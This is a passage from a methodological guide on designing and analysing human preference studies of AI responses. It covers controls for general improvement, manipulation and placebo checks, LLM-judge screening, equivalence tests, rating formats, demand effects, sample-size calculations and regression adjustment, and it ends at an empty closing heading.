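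A safer approach is for the designer to collect arguments from people who hold each view, choose some of similar strength and ask the model only to put them into sentences. This also gives a wider choice of arguments. *Argument Collapse* examined newspaper debates and found that 65.3% of the main arguments in human essays were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in model-written essays. Once the responses are written, someone who holds the view in the contrast response can check that the response presents it fairly.

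### A control for general improvement

When a model rewrites a response to add a behavior, it may also improve the response in other ways, and the designer may then credit the principle with the whole improvement. Hitzig and colleagues included a control for this when they tested CoVal.

CoVal's criteria came from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* study, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked model-written responses reflecting different viewpoints. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they also rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. This full set includes criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version, CoVal-core, has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

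The researchers used the criteria to score responses. With the full set, the score of a response *y* is

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in S(y)} \bar{r}_i\, n_i^{1/4}$$

where *S(y)* is the set of criteria that *y* satisfies, $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion *i*, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and *M* is the highest total that any response could reach. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. With CoVal-core, the score is simply the share of criteria that the response satisfies.

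To find out whether these scores predict what people like, the researchers recruited 982 raters. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study, and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. They ranked three versions of a response to each of up to 20 prompts, out of a pool of 140:

- **Original:** the response that participants in the first study had ranked highest.
- **Criterion-guided rewrite:** a model revised the original up to three times, adding one criterion each time.
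- **General rewrite:** a model revised the original the same number of times, aiming only for helpfulness and clarity.

When two versions had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. This held for both sets of criteria and both groups of raters, and larger gaps in score predicted preferences more reliably.

The researchers also averaged the raters' rankings for each prompt and checked how often the scores ordered two versions the same way as the average. Agreement was 0.75 for the full criteria and 0.76 for CoVal-core, compared with 0.5 by chance. These figures are higher than 60% because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. If 60 of 100 raters prefer one version, a score that ranks it higher matches only those 60 raters but also matches the group's average ranking.

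The criteria therefore carry information about what people prefer. But this doesn't show that people like any particular criterion, and Hitzig and colleagues don't report how often each version won.

The general rewrite shows how much a response gains from revision alone. Suppose the original has a Bradley–Terry score of 0, the general rewrite 0.4 and the criterion-guided rewrite 0.6. The criterion-guided rewrite would beat the original in 65% of votes but the general rewrite in only 55%. Two-thirds of its lead over the original would come from improvements the model could have made without the criteria. The paraphrase control proposed in *Compared to What?* accounts for the effect of changing the wording but not for the model's attempt to write a better answer.

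This control can also hide a real effect. A model asked to make a one-sided answer about basic income more helpful may add the critics' case. Both rewrites would then present both sides, so comparing them would show little about whether people like balance. The designer should check the general rewrite for the target behavior and, if necessary, tell the model not to add it.

The criterion-guided rewrites in the study can each apply as many as three criteria, so they don't isolate a single principle. For example, a rewritten response about basic income might cite pilot studies, present both sides and discuss whether the payments would discourage work. If raters prefer it, that could be because of any of these additions or the extra length.

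To test a single clause, the designer can keep the three versions (the original, a general rewrite and a criterion-guided rewrite) but add only one criterion. Both rewrites get one revision and the same word budget. A statement with several clauses needs a separate criterion-guided rewrite for each clause. If every rewrite starts from the same original, one general rewrite can serve as the control for all the criterion-guided ones, as long as it contains none of the behaviors under test.

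## Checking a pair before raters see it

Matching length, tone and helpfulness makes a pair more likely to isolate the target behavior, but the designer still has to find out whether it worked. Before collecting any ratings, the designer can take each pair through five steps:

1. Confirm that readers notice the target behavior.
2. Test a fixed list of off-target attributes, such as friendliness and apparent expertise, one at a time.
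3. If a model rewrote a whole response, have it reverse the change, and compare the result with the original.
4. Repair or reject pairs that fail.
5. Record the differences that remain.

The designer should write the list for step 2 before seeing any results and use it for every pair. Otherwise, the designer could easily leave out an attribute on which a favorite pair does badly.

### Whether readers notice the behavior

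A manipulation check tests whether readers perceive the intended difference between two responses. For the basic-income pair, the designer could ask, "Which response says more about the case against basic income?" The question's wording should follow the specification's description of what a reader would see. Asking "Which is more balanced?" is riskier because some readers will pick whichever response they agree with.

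Some contrasts are easy to miss when a reader sees only one response. Everything in the encouraging answer to the novelist is true, so a reader who sees only that answer and doesn't know how long first novels usually are can't tell that anything is missing. The same reader would probably notice the omission if they saw both answers side by side. The check should therefore show the responses the same way the main study does.

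A pilot group separate from the raters should check each pair. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that putting a check inside an experiment causes problems. A rater who has just answered a question about the case against basic income will look for that case in the next pair.

Passing the check shows only that the behavior is visible. *Making inferential leaps*, an article on such checks, says that a manipulation should change the intended concept "and only that construct". A question about the target can't show that nothing else changed. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues likewise argue in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* that a check can't rule out other explanations for a result. The first basic-income pair would have passed easily, even though the balanced answer was more than three times as long as the other.

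### What else readers infer

Readers also draw conclusions about things that a text doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this with a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of democracy, they told some people that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked each group whether they would support attacking it. But people who read "a democracy" were also more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, and they might have opposed an attack for any of those reasons.

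Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. Let $Z$ be 1 for one version and 0 for the other, and let $B_i$ be what reader $i$ believes about some background feature, such as where the country lies. Information equivalence then requires

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

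A response pair can break this condition even if all the other words match. In the pair about squeaking brakes, the cautious response begins with a statement of uncertainty, so some readers may conclude that its writer knows less about cars. If 60% of raters choose the confident response, they may dislike caution, or they may want advice from someone who seems to know more.

As with length, whether this is a problem depends on what the designer wants to learn. A developer predicting users' reactions should keep the loss of apparent expertise in the pair, but someone asking whether people value candor for its own sake should remove it.

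Dafoe and colleagues detect unwanted inferences with placebo questions, which ask about things that the change was not supposed to affect. A good placebo question has three properties:

- The change in the text could plausibly shift people's answers.
- Those answers could influence the final rating.
- The target behavior doesn't actually alter the thing the question asks about.

The question "How much does the writer know about cars?" has all three properties, but "How useful is the response?" lacks the third, because adding a caveat can itself make advice less useful. To get this third property in their study, Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that people's answers wouldn't describe the results of democracy.

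They put ten placebo questions to 3,080 Americans, covering region, religion, oil reserves, trade and other features. With a basic description of the country, the word "democracy" shifted the average answer to all ten. They then tried three remedies:

- **Asking people to think abstractly.** Telling them that the situation was general and not about a specific country made little difference.
- **Stating more details.** Describing the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region, religion or oil.
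- **Describing a chance event.** In this version, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives, and democracy with him, or dies, and the army takes over. This worked best, but the result applies only to countries where one bullet could end democracy.

This suggests that asking raters to ignore what a caveat implies about expertise would do little. Giving both answers about the brakes the same technical detail might help, though perhaps only with how expert they seem. The designer could imitate the gunshot by telling raters that a coin toss decided whether the assistant would mention its uncertainty, but this would draw attention to the caveat, and raters might not believe it. In another of the experiments, a lottery for childcare places reduced but did not eliminate people's inferences about an employer.

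The direction of these inferences is fairly predictable. People assumed that the democracy had the features real democracies tend to have. A designer can therefore look at what usually accompanies a behavior in ordinary responses and add placebo questions about those features.

### Limits of word counts and keyword scores

A result from Chen and colleagues shows why it is risky to let a program look for off-target differences, though it would be cheaper. They linked people's stated priorities to the ratings they gave, using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 models. Participants rated responses and also judged their favorite one in each conversation on seven attributes, such as whether it was factual and informative.

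The researchers designed a text measure for each attribute. For "factual and informative", a program counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, leaving out words that begin a sentence. For "safe", it counted phrases expressing caution. They then estimated how strongly each measure was associated with what participants perceived, holding the other measures constant. The results are in standard deviations, so 0.09 means that a response one standard deviation further ahead on the measure seemed 0.09 standard deviations better on the attribute.

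Perceived factuality rose by only 0.01 with the measure designed for it, but by 0.09 with length. Perceived safety had almost no association with cautious phrases (−0.01). The measure for presenting multiple viewpoints, a count of phrases that introduce them, did better at 0.08, but the figure for length was 0.09. A designer checking whether one answer about basic income seemed more balanced would have learned about as much from a word count as from counting those phrases.

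All these associations are small, partly because participants judged only their favorite responses and gave most of them high marks. Better measures might show stronger associations, since nobody independently checked that these captured the intended attributes. A designer couldn't tell from the scores alone whether they did. A program can check length and formatting, but the designer has to ask people whether two responses seem equally informative, cautious or expert.

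### Asking a language model about one attribute at a time

Having people check every draft is too slow and expensive, so a language model can screen pairs first. This works only if the model can compare two responses on one attribute without defaulting to the one it would rate higher overall.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response overall and also compared the two on 87 attributes. The researchers asked about each attribute in a separate request, then repeated the request with the responses in reverse order. They set aside two models that strongly favored one position. Any two of the remaining models agreed on which response had more of an attribute 91.9% of the time when they preferred the same response overall, and 85.9% of the time when they preferred different ones. For example, the 19 models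 split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about home workouts was better, but all of them judged the same one more specific.

Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs selected because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed with each other on the better response 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well a model would check an isolated pair. The comparison between models includes only attributes on which each model gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many close calls. In a good isolated pair, nearly every off-target attribute is a close call. When models preferred different responses, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%.

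The drop from 91.9% to 85.9% may mean that overall preference affects some of the answers, and training can make this worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that judges a pair on several criteria before choosing a winner. When they trained it further using only the correct winners, its accuracy at picking them rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Part of their remedy was a second model that judges each criterion without seeing the others or the final choice. It can also declare a tie, an option that any model checking an isolated pair needs. An answer that changes when the designer swaps the order of the responses should also count as a tie.

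Putting several attributes in one request saves money but changes the answers. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations on up to ten criteria, either together or one by one. About 89% of individual verdicts were the same both ways, but the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Repeating an identical request gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

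One cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in models that scored Brazilian exam essays on five skills. The measure was the correlation between a model's scores that real differences in skill don't explain. Scoring each skill in a separate request cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained human raters in a comparison on English essays. So human readers, too, should answer only one or two questions about each pair.

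Asking a model the same question many times doesn't solve these problems. Sunkavalli found that repetition made scores more consistent, but still not as accurate as a second trained person's. Switching to a newer version of a model shifted average scores by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A designer should use one version of the model for all the pairs and compare some of its answers with people's.

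### Showing that a difference is small enough

Suppose the isolated basic-income pair has passed a model's screening. The designer asks 40 people which response is friendlier, on a scale from −3 (the contrast response is much friendlier) through 0 (no difference) to +3 (the complying response is much friendlier). The ratings average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A conventional significance test gives *p* = 0.20, so the designer reports "no significant difference" and treats the two responses as equally friendly.

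A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference. Researchers using the conventional test assume there is no difference and reject that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. With few readers, the data often won't be, even if a difference exists. The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

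Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, recommend reversing the burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter and must produce evidence against that. This requires a margin, Δ, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore.

The designer can derive the margin from its effect on votes. Suppose earlier studies suggest that each point of friendliness adds about 0.5 to a response's Bradley–Terry score. If the designer tolerates an error of 0.15 in the score, which would turn an even vote into a 54% to 46% split, the margin is 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.3 friendliness points in either direction.

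The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. If *M* is the average, *SD* the standard deviation and *n* the number of readers, then

$$t_L = \frac{M + \Delta}{SD/\sqrt{n}} \qquad t_U = \frac{M - \Delta}{SD/\sqrt{n}}$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence that the true difference is above −Δ, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence that it is below Δ. The pair passes if both results are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and Δ.

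For the 40 readers, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.57. The check is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and differences almost twice the margin. The interval extends 0.32 on each side of the average, which is more than the margin, so this pair would have failed even if the average had been zero.

If there is truly no difference, the number of readers needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

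$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, SD^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{8.56 \times 1.44}{0.09} \approx 137$$

Halving the margin would quadruple this number.

The designer now recruits 200 new readers for each of five questions, using the same margin for every off-target attribute. Positive averages favor the complying response:

| Which response... | Average | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| says more about the case against basic income? | 2.10 | 1.98 to 2.22 | Readers notice the target behavior |
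| is friendlier? | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | Close enough |
| gives more detail? | −0.16 | −0.28 to −0.04 | A real difference, but close enough |
| is better argued? | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.33 | Inconclusive |
| seems to come from someone who knows more economics? | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.59 | Too different |

A conventional test would have shown a significant difference in detail but not in the arguments. Under the equivalence test, the difference in detail is too small to matter, but more evidence is needed on the arguments.

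The designer has to set the margin before seeing the data. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have enough participants to detect, but this would give a designer with a small budget a wide margin. Lakens also suggests defining the margin in terms of the observed standard deviation, but *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns against this because a margin that depends on the observed data invalidates the test.

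If no margin is easy to defend, Hartman and Hidalgo recommend reporting the smallest one the data would support, which is 0.24 for friendliness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger differences, but someone still has to argue that a difference of 0.24 wouldn't matter.

### Repairing, rejecting and recording

When a model has rewritten a whole response, reversing the edit can reveal unintended changes. The designer tells the model to restore the original behavior and compares the result with the original text. With the misspelled film review, for example, the reversed text would have lacked the original typos, showing that the model had corrected the spelling. Unlike in a double rewrite, raters never see the reversed text. A close match doesn't prove that the pair is sound, because the model might make the response colder during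 the edit and warmer again during the reversal. This check is unnecessary if the designer only pasted in a single sentence, because a program can confirm that the rest is identical.

In the invented results, the complying response seems to come from someone who knows more economics. A writer who can explain the critics' case has presumably read more widely, so this resembles the inference from "a democracy" to a rich ally. The designer could put more economics into the supporters' extra sentence in the contrast response. New readers should then answer all five questions, because the change might also make that response more detailed or better argued.

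Repeated attempts make a pair more likely to pass by luck. If the true difference equals the margin, a pair has about a 5% chance of passing the test for that attribute. If the repairs change nothing, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 23%. The designer should set a limit on repairs in advance and reject a pair that still fails at the limit, unless the behavior itself seems to cause the remaining difference. In that case the designer can keep the pair and narrow the claim, for example to "people prefer answers that present both sides, perhaps partly because the writer seems better informed."

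A designer should reject a pair only for failing these checks. If the designer also drops pairs because the complying response lost, the remaining pairs will favor the principle whatever people think of it. The record for each clause should include the number of rejected pairs, the reasons for rejecting them, and the averages and intervals for the remaining pairs.

Five questions with 200 readers each require 1,000 answers per pair, which few projects could afford for dozens of pairs. A cheaper plan is to have a model screen every pair, spread the human readers across all of them, and run the equivalence test on the average for each attribute. The margin of error must then reflect the number of both pairs and readers, since 1,000 readers of the same three pairs provide little evidence about the others. As with double rewriting, a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular pair is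 sound.

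## Collecting and analysing the ratings

Once a pair has passed its checks, the designer has to decide what to ask about it. One rater could give different answers to these three questions about the basic-income pair:

| Question | What the answers measure |
|---|---|
| Which response is better overall? | Support for the behavior |
| Which response does more to present both sides? | Whether raters can see the behavior |
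| How good is this response, from 1 to 7? (Each rater sees only one.) | How much the behavior matters to people who can't compare |

The question about which response is better overall directly tests support for the principle. The question about presenting both sides is only a manipulation check, since a rater can find one response more balanced and still prefer the other.

The instructions to raters should not suggest what to look for. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. That suits a general test of quality, but in a test of balance, adding "balance" to the list would tell raters to reward the behavior under test.

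Designers may also want to ask raters why they chose a response. The answers can suggest problems with a pair, but they are weak evidence about what caused a vote. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave reflected the qualities they perceived in a response more than features such as its length. A rater who writes "it was more informative" may be describing a real impression without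 knowing what produced it.

### Side by side or one at a time

A single difference between two responses stands out when raters see them side by side. Users normally see only one response, so raters may give the behavior more weight than users would.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary would pay more, though that difference alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.1). The reversal between seeing both and seeing only one was highly significant.

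Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Comparing the dictionaries makes the number of entries meaningful, so it has more influence on the students' judgements.

Coverage of opposing arguments may work like the number of entries, since someone who reads only one answer is more likely to notice an unfriendly tone than a missing argument. Friendliness and other features are about equal in an isolated pair, so comparing the two answers is more likely to exaggerate a preference for balance than to reverse it. The exaggeration still matters to a developer deciding whether balance is worth a longer answer.

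Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that comparisons exaggerate differences of degree more than differences of kind. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate how happy they would be, from 1 to 9. Some students compared four sales figures, and others saw only one:

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when seeing only this one |
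|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points of happiness. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points. But comparing the figures did not exaggerate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, where the change is from failure to some success.

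This bias can lead people to choose the option they will enjoy less. In another experiment, 65% of students chose writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate over writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Among students who were assigned just one combination, those given the success and the small chocolate were much happier.

The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poetry result but not a result about lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Hsee and Zhang also found no bias when students judged a familiar measure, the grade a professor gave the book. If the bias applies to AI responses, the weaker-degree contrast for basic income, which mentions the critics only briefly,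 is probably more susceptible to it than the omission contrast.

Tests with AI judges found a similar difference between the two ways of asking. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing response in existing pairs and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to it in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% when they scored each response separately. The judges were Llama and Qwen models, so the figures may not apply to people. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are less sensitive, in which case they could also miss real effects.

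Bansal and colleagues converted people's separate ratings of the responses in 500 pairs into choices and checked these against people's direct comparisons, which allowed ties. The results differed for about 59% of pairs, usually because one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

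The better method depends on the purpose. Side-by-side choices show what people prefer when they can see the alternative, so they suit principles about information people might not know they were missing. Separate ratings show whether people react to the behavior when they see it on its own. If the balanced answer wins 65% of comparisons but gets the same average rating as the one-sided answer, people may prefer balance when they can compare the two but not miss it much when they see only the one-sided answer.

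The cleanest approach is to have one group rate each response separately and another group compare the pair. If the same people must do both, they should give the separate ratings first, before they have seen the contrast. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes a design with this order, in which participants rate responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hides the number, then choose between them or declare a tie.

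The designer should not use the ratings to decide which pairs people compare. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), the researchers selected pairs for side-by-side comparison after seeing the ratings from an earlier experiment. Participants preferred the responses that took account of a user's implied meaning in 67.6% of 290 choices, but the researchers warn that this figure does not estimate preferences across all their prompts.

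### Whether raters try to please the researcher

A conspicuous difference could also reveal what the designer is testing. Raters might then vote for the balanced response because they think the designer wants them to. Researchers call this a demand effect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in five surveys with more than 12,000 participants. They repeated five well-known political science designs and told a random subset of participants what the researchers expected to find. In the design most like a response pair, people chose between two news items shown side by side. Telling them that people tend to prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party did not strengthen that preference. Across all five designs, revealing the hypothesis did not generally change the results.

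Many participants hadn't taken in the hypothesis. In the first survey, stating it outright raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect in one experiment by 14 points. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

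These results suggest that raters are unlikely to choose balance just to please the designer. They don't rule out distinction bias, because a rater can give too much weight to an obvious difference without trying to help anyone. Mummolo and Peterson also distinguish demand effects from social desirability, the wish to give a respectable answer, which could favor "both sides" whatever the designer expects. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, raters who guess the purpose could inflate an effect by two or three points, which is small for a 70% majority but would be a large part of a 55% majority's lead.

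A few simple precautions address all of these concerns. The designer can mix in filler pairs that differ in other ways, so that raters don't see the same contrast repeatedly. Pairs made for other clauses work well as filler and also provide useful data. A rater who judges twelve pairs might see three about balance and nine about honesty, caution and tone. The designer can also have each response rated on its own, so that no rater sees the contrast.

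The designer can also leave the specific purpose out of the instructions and say only, truthfully, that the study is about which AI answers people prefer. Researchers sometimes invent a cover story instead, but Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that such deception is often unnecessary.

### Order and ties

Position can influence a choice even when nothing else differs. Wu recounts an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

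The designer should therefore put the complying response on the left for a random half of the raters of each pair. Suppose it wins 65% of votes when shown on the left and 55% when shown on the right. The average is 60%, and position shifts the result by five points either way. If every rater had seen it on the left, the designer would have reported 65%. To measure how much position affects individual raters, the designer can show the same person some pairs in both orders, as in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023).

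Repeated pairs also reveal raters who answer inconsistently. In an analysis of existing ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But with isolated pairs, inconsistent answers may be sincere. Someone who doesn't care about balance has no reason to choose the same response twice, and excluding such people would make the principle look more important than it is. The designer should set any rule for excluding raters in advance and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

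Raters need a "no difference" option. Without one, a rater with no preference has to pick a response anyway, perhaps because of its position or a stray word. In Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, people called the responses equal 31% of the time, even though the pairs were not designed to be similar.

AI judges may need more than the option to declare a tie. In Tripathi and colleagues' study, judges with that option used it in only 2–7% of comparisons between responses of equal quality, but when they scored such responses separately, the scores matched 85–93% of the time. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that when AI judges had to choose between answers they had scored equally, the choices of one judge, GPT-6 Sol, matched human choices less often than its score-based preferences did, though only 17 pairs were involved.

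The designer should report ties instead of dropping them. Consider two invented results:

| | Prefer complying | Prefer contrast | No difference | Complying share, ties dropped | Complying share, ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60% | 58% |
| Clause 2 | 12% | 8% | 80% | 60% | 52% |

Four out of five raters had no preference between the responses for clause 2. If the designer drops the ties, the two clauses look equally popular.

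### How many ratings, and how many prompts

The smaller the preference, the more ratings a designer needs to detect it. Designers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the preference is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, without ties, the number of independent ratings is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

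where *p* is the true share of raters who prefer the complying response. If *p* is 60%, the designer needs 194 ratings. If it is 55%, the number rises to 783.

Separate ratings also require many raters. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two averages, the designer needs about 393 people for each response, or 786 in all.

These figures assume that every rating is independent, but 20 ratings of the same pair are not. If the critics' case happens to be weak in one pair, it will put off many of that pair's raters. Statisticians measure this with the within-pair correlation, ρ, which is 0 if votes on the same pair are no more alike than votes on different pairs. With *m* raters per pair, the designer multiplies the required number by the design effect:

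$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 raters per pair and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. This raises the number of ratings needed from 783 to about 2,270, spread over 114 pairs. Even a correlation of 0.1 means the true vote share varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

Badly made pairs raise the correlation. In the earlier example of rewriting errors, the complying response won 92% of votes in half the pairs and 17% in the other half. The correlation there would be about 0.56, and the designer would need roughly 9,200 ratings.

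More prompts therefore help more than more raters per prompt. The table shows four ways to spend 2,000 ratings when the correlation is 0.1 and each prompt has one pair:

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 183 | ±7.2 points |
| 100 | 20 | 690 | ±3.7 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1,429 | ±2.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |

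Extra raters make the result for each pair more precise, but they can't show whether other pairs would give the same result. A set of *k* pairs can't provide the equivalent of more than *k*/ρ independent ratings, however many people rate them. With 20 pairs, the limit is 200. To detect a 55% preference, the designer needs at least 79 pairs, even with unlimited raters.

Each new pair also takes work to write and check, so one rater per prompt is rarely practical. The designer could estimate the correlation in a pilot study, then choose the numbers of prompts and raters that give enough power with the least work.

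Votes by the same person are also related. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much weight they give to certain features, especially length. Some raters will likewise favor balance in most pairs they see. An analysis can allow for both kinds of correlation by including a term for each rater and each pair:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that rater *i* chooses the complying response in pair *j*. The term $u_i$ is how much more than average that rater favors complying responses, and $v_j$ is how much more than average raters favor the complying response in that pair. The average lead, β, is on the Bradley–Terry scale.

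### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Even a carefully checked set of pairs will have some off-target differences. If the designer has measured them, regression can estimate what the lead would be without them. Let $L_j$ be the difference in length between the responses in pair *j*, and $F_j$ the difference in friendliness, both measured as complying minus contrast:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta + \gamma_1 L_j + \gamma_2 F_j + u_i + v_j$$

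Now β is the estimated lead when the two responses are equally long and equally friendly. Suppose the complying responses lead by an average of 0.4, or 60% of votes, and are friendlier by an average of 0.2 points. If each point of friendliness adds 0.5 to the lead, friendliness accounts for 0.1, and the adjusted lead is 0.3, or about 57% of votes.

This works only if the differences vary enough from pair to pair, and it can't correct for a difference the designer didn't measure.

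*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) examines these problems for ordinary texts, using ratings or other outcomes for one text at a time. The isolated effect of a behavior is its effect when the rest of the language has the same distribution whether or not the behavior is present. The natural effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the behavior. To separate the two, an analyst has to describe the rest of each text in numbers, which always leaves out some information.

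Their estimator combines two models. The first predicts a text's rating from whether the behavior is present and a description of everything else in the text. The second uses the description to predict how likely the behavior is to be present, and texts where its actual presence or absence was unlikely get more weight. For example, if the second model gives a text a 5% chance of being balanced, and it is balanced, the text gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The estimate is correct on average if either model is right, provided the description captures what matters.

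Two measures show how trustworthy the estimate is, and smaller is better for both:

$$\sigma^2 = E[(Y - g)^2] \qquad \nu^2 = E[w^2]$$

Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared difference between the first model's prediction, *g*, and the actual rating, *Y*. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight, *w*. Overlap becomes large when the description nearly determines whether the behavior is present, because a few surprising texts then dominate the result.

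A richer description usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap. For the basic-income answers, a description of only length and friendliness may miss much of what raters care about. A description that captures every phrase will include "critics reply", which almost guarantees that the answer is balanced. The analyst then has hardly any one-sided answers with similar descriptions for comparison.

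Lin and colleagues combine the two measures into a robustness value, where τ is the estimated effect:

$$RV = \frac{|\tau|}{\sigma\nu}$$

A higher value means that the omitted features would have to matter more before the true effect could be zero or have the opposite sign. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.3 rating points with either of two descriptions:

| Description | σ | ν | Robustness value |
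|---|---|---|---|
| Length and friendliness | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.125 |
| Every phrase | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.065 |

The richer description predicts ratings better, but the estimate is only about half as robust.

Lin and colleagues ran a test on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Their estimates moved closer to the truth as they expanded the description from two categories of words to nine. Overlap worsened, but the gain in fidelity mattered more. In a second test, they used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the results against a clinical trial. The estimates were so uncertain that their intervals included both the trial's result and zero. Compressing two of the most detailed descriptions moved their estimates into the trial's confidence interval.

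Isolated pairs largely avoid the trade-off, because length, tone and examples do little to distinguish the two responses. Adjustment can then correct small imbalances, but it is a poor substitute for matching when the differences are large.

The designer also has to decide what to adjust for. Humphreys (2026), in *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, points out that the choice of controls changes the question a survey experiment answers. In one of his examples, an attribute has no effect on quality but tends to occur with attributes that do. People's apparent preference for it is +0.25, −0.25 or 0, depending on which other attributes the survey mentions, and each figure correctly answers a different question.

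Raters may like balanced answers because they trust the people who write them. If so, adjusting for trust could remove the whole preference, and the designer might wrongly conclude that nobody cares about balance. Length and greetings are safer to adjust for when the aim is to hold them fixed. A designer who adjusts for a consequence of the behavior, such as trust or apparent expertise, should also report the unadjusted result.

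### What the final label states
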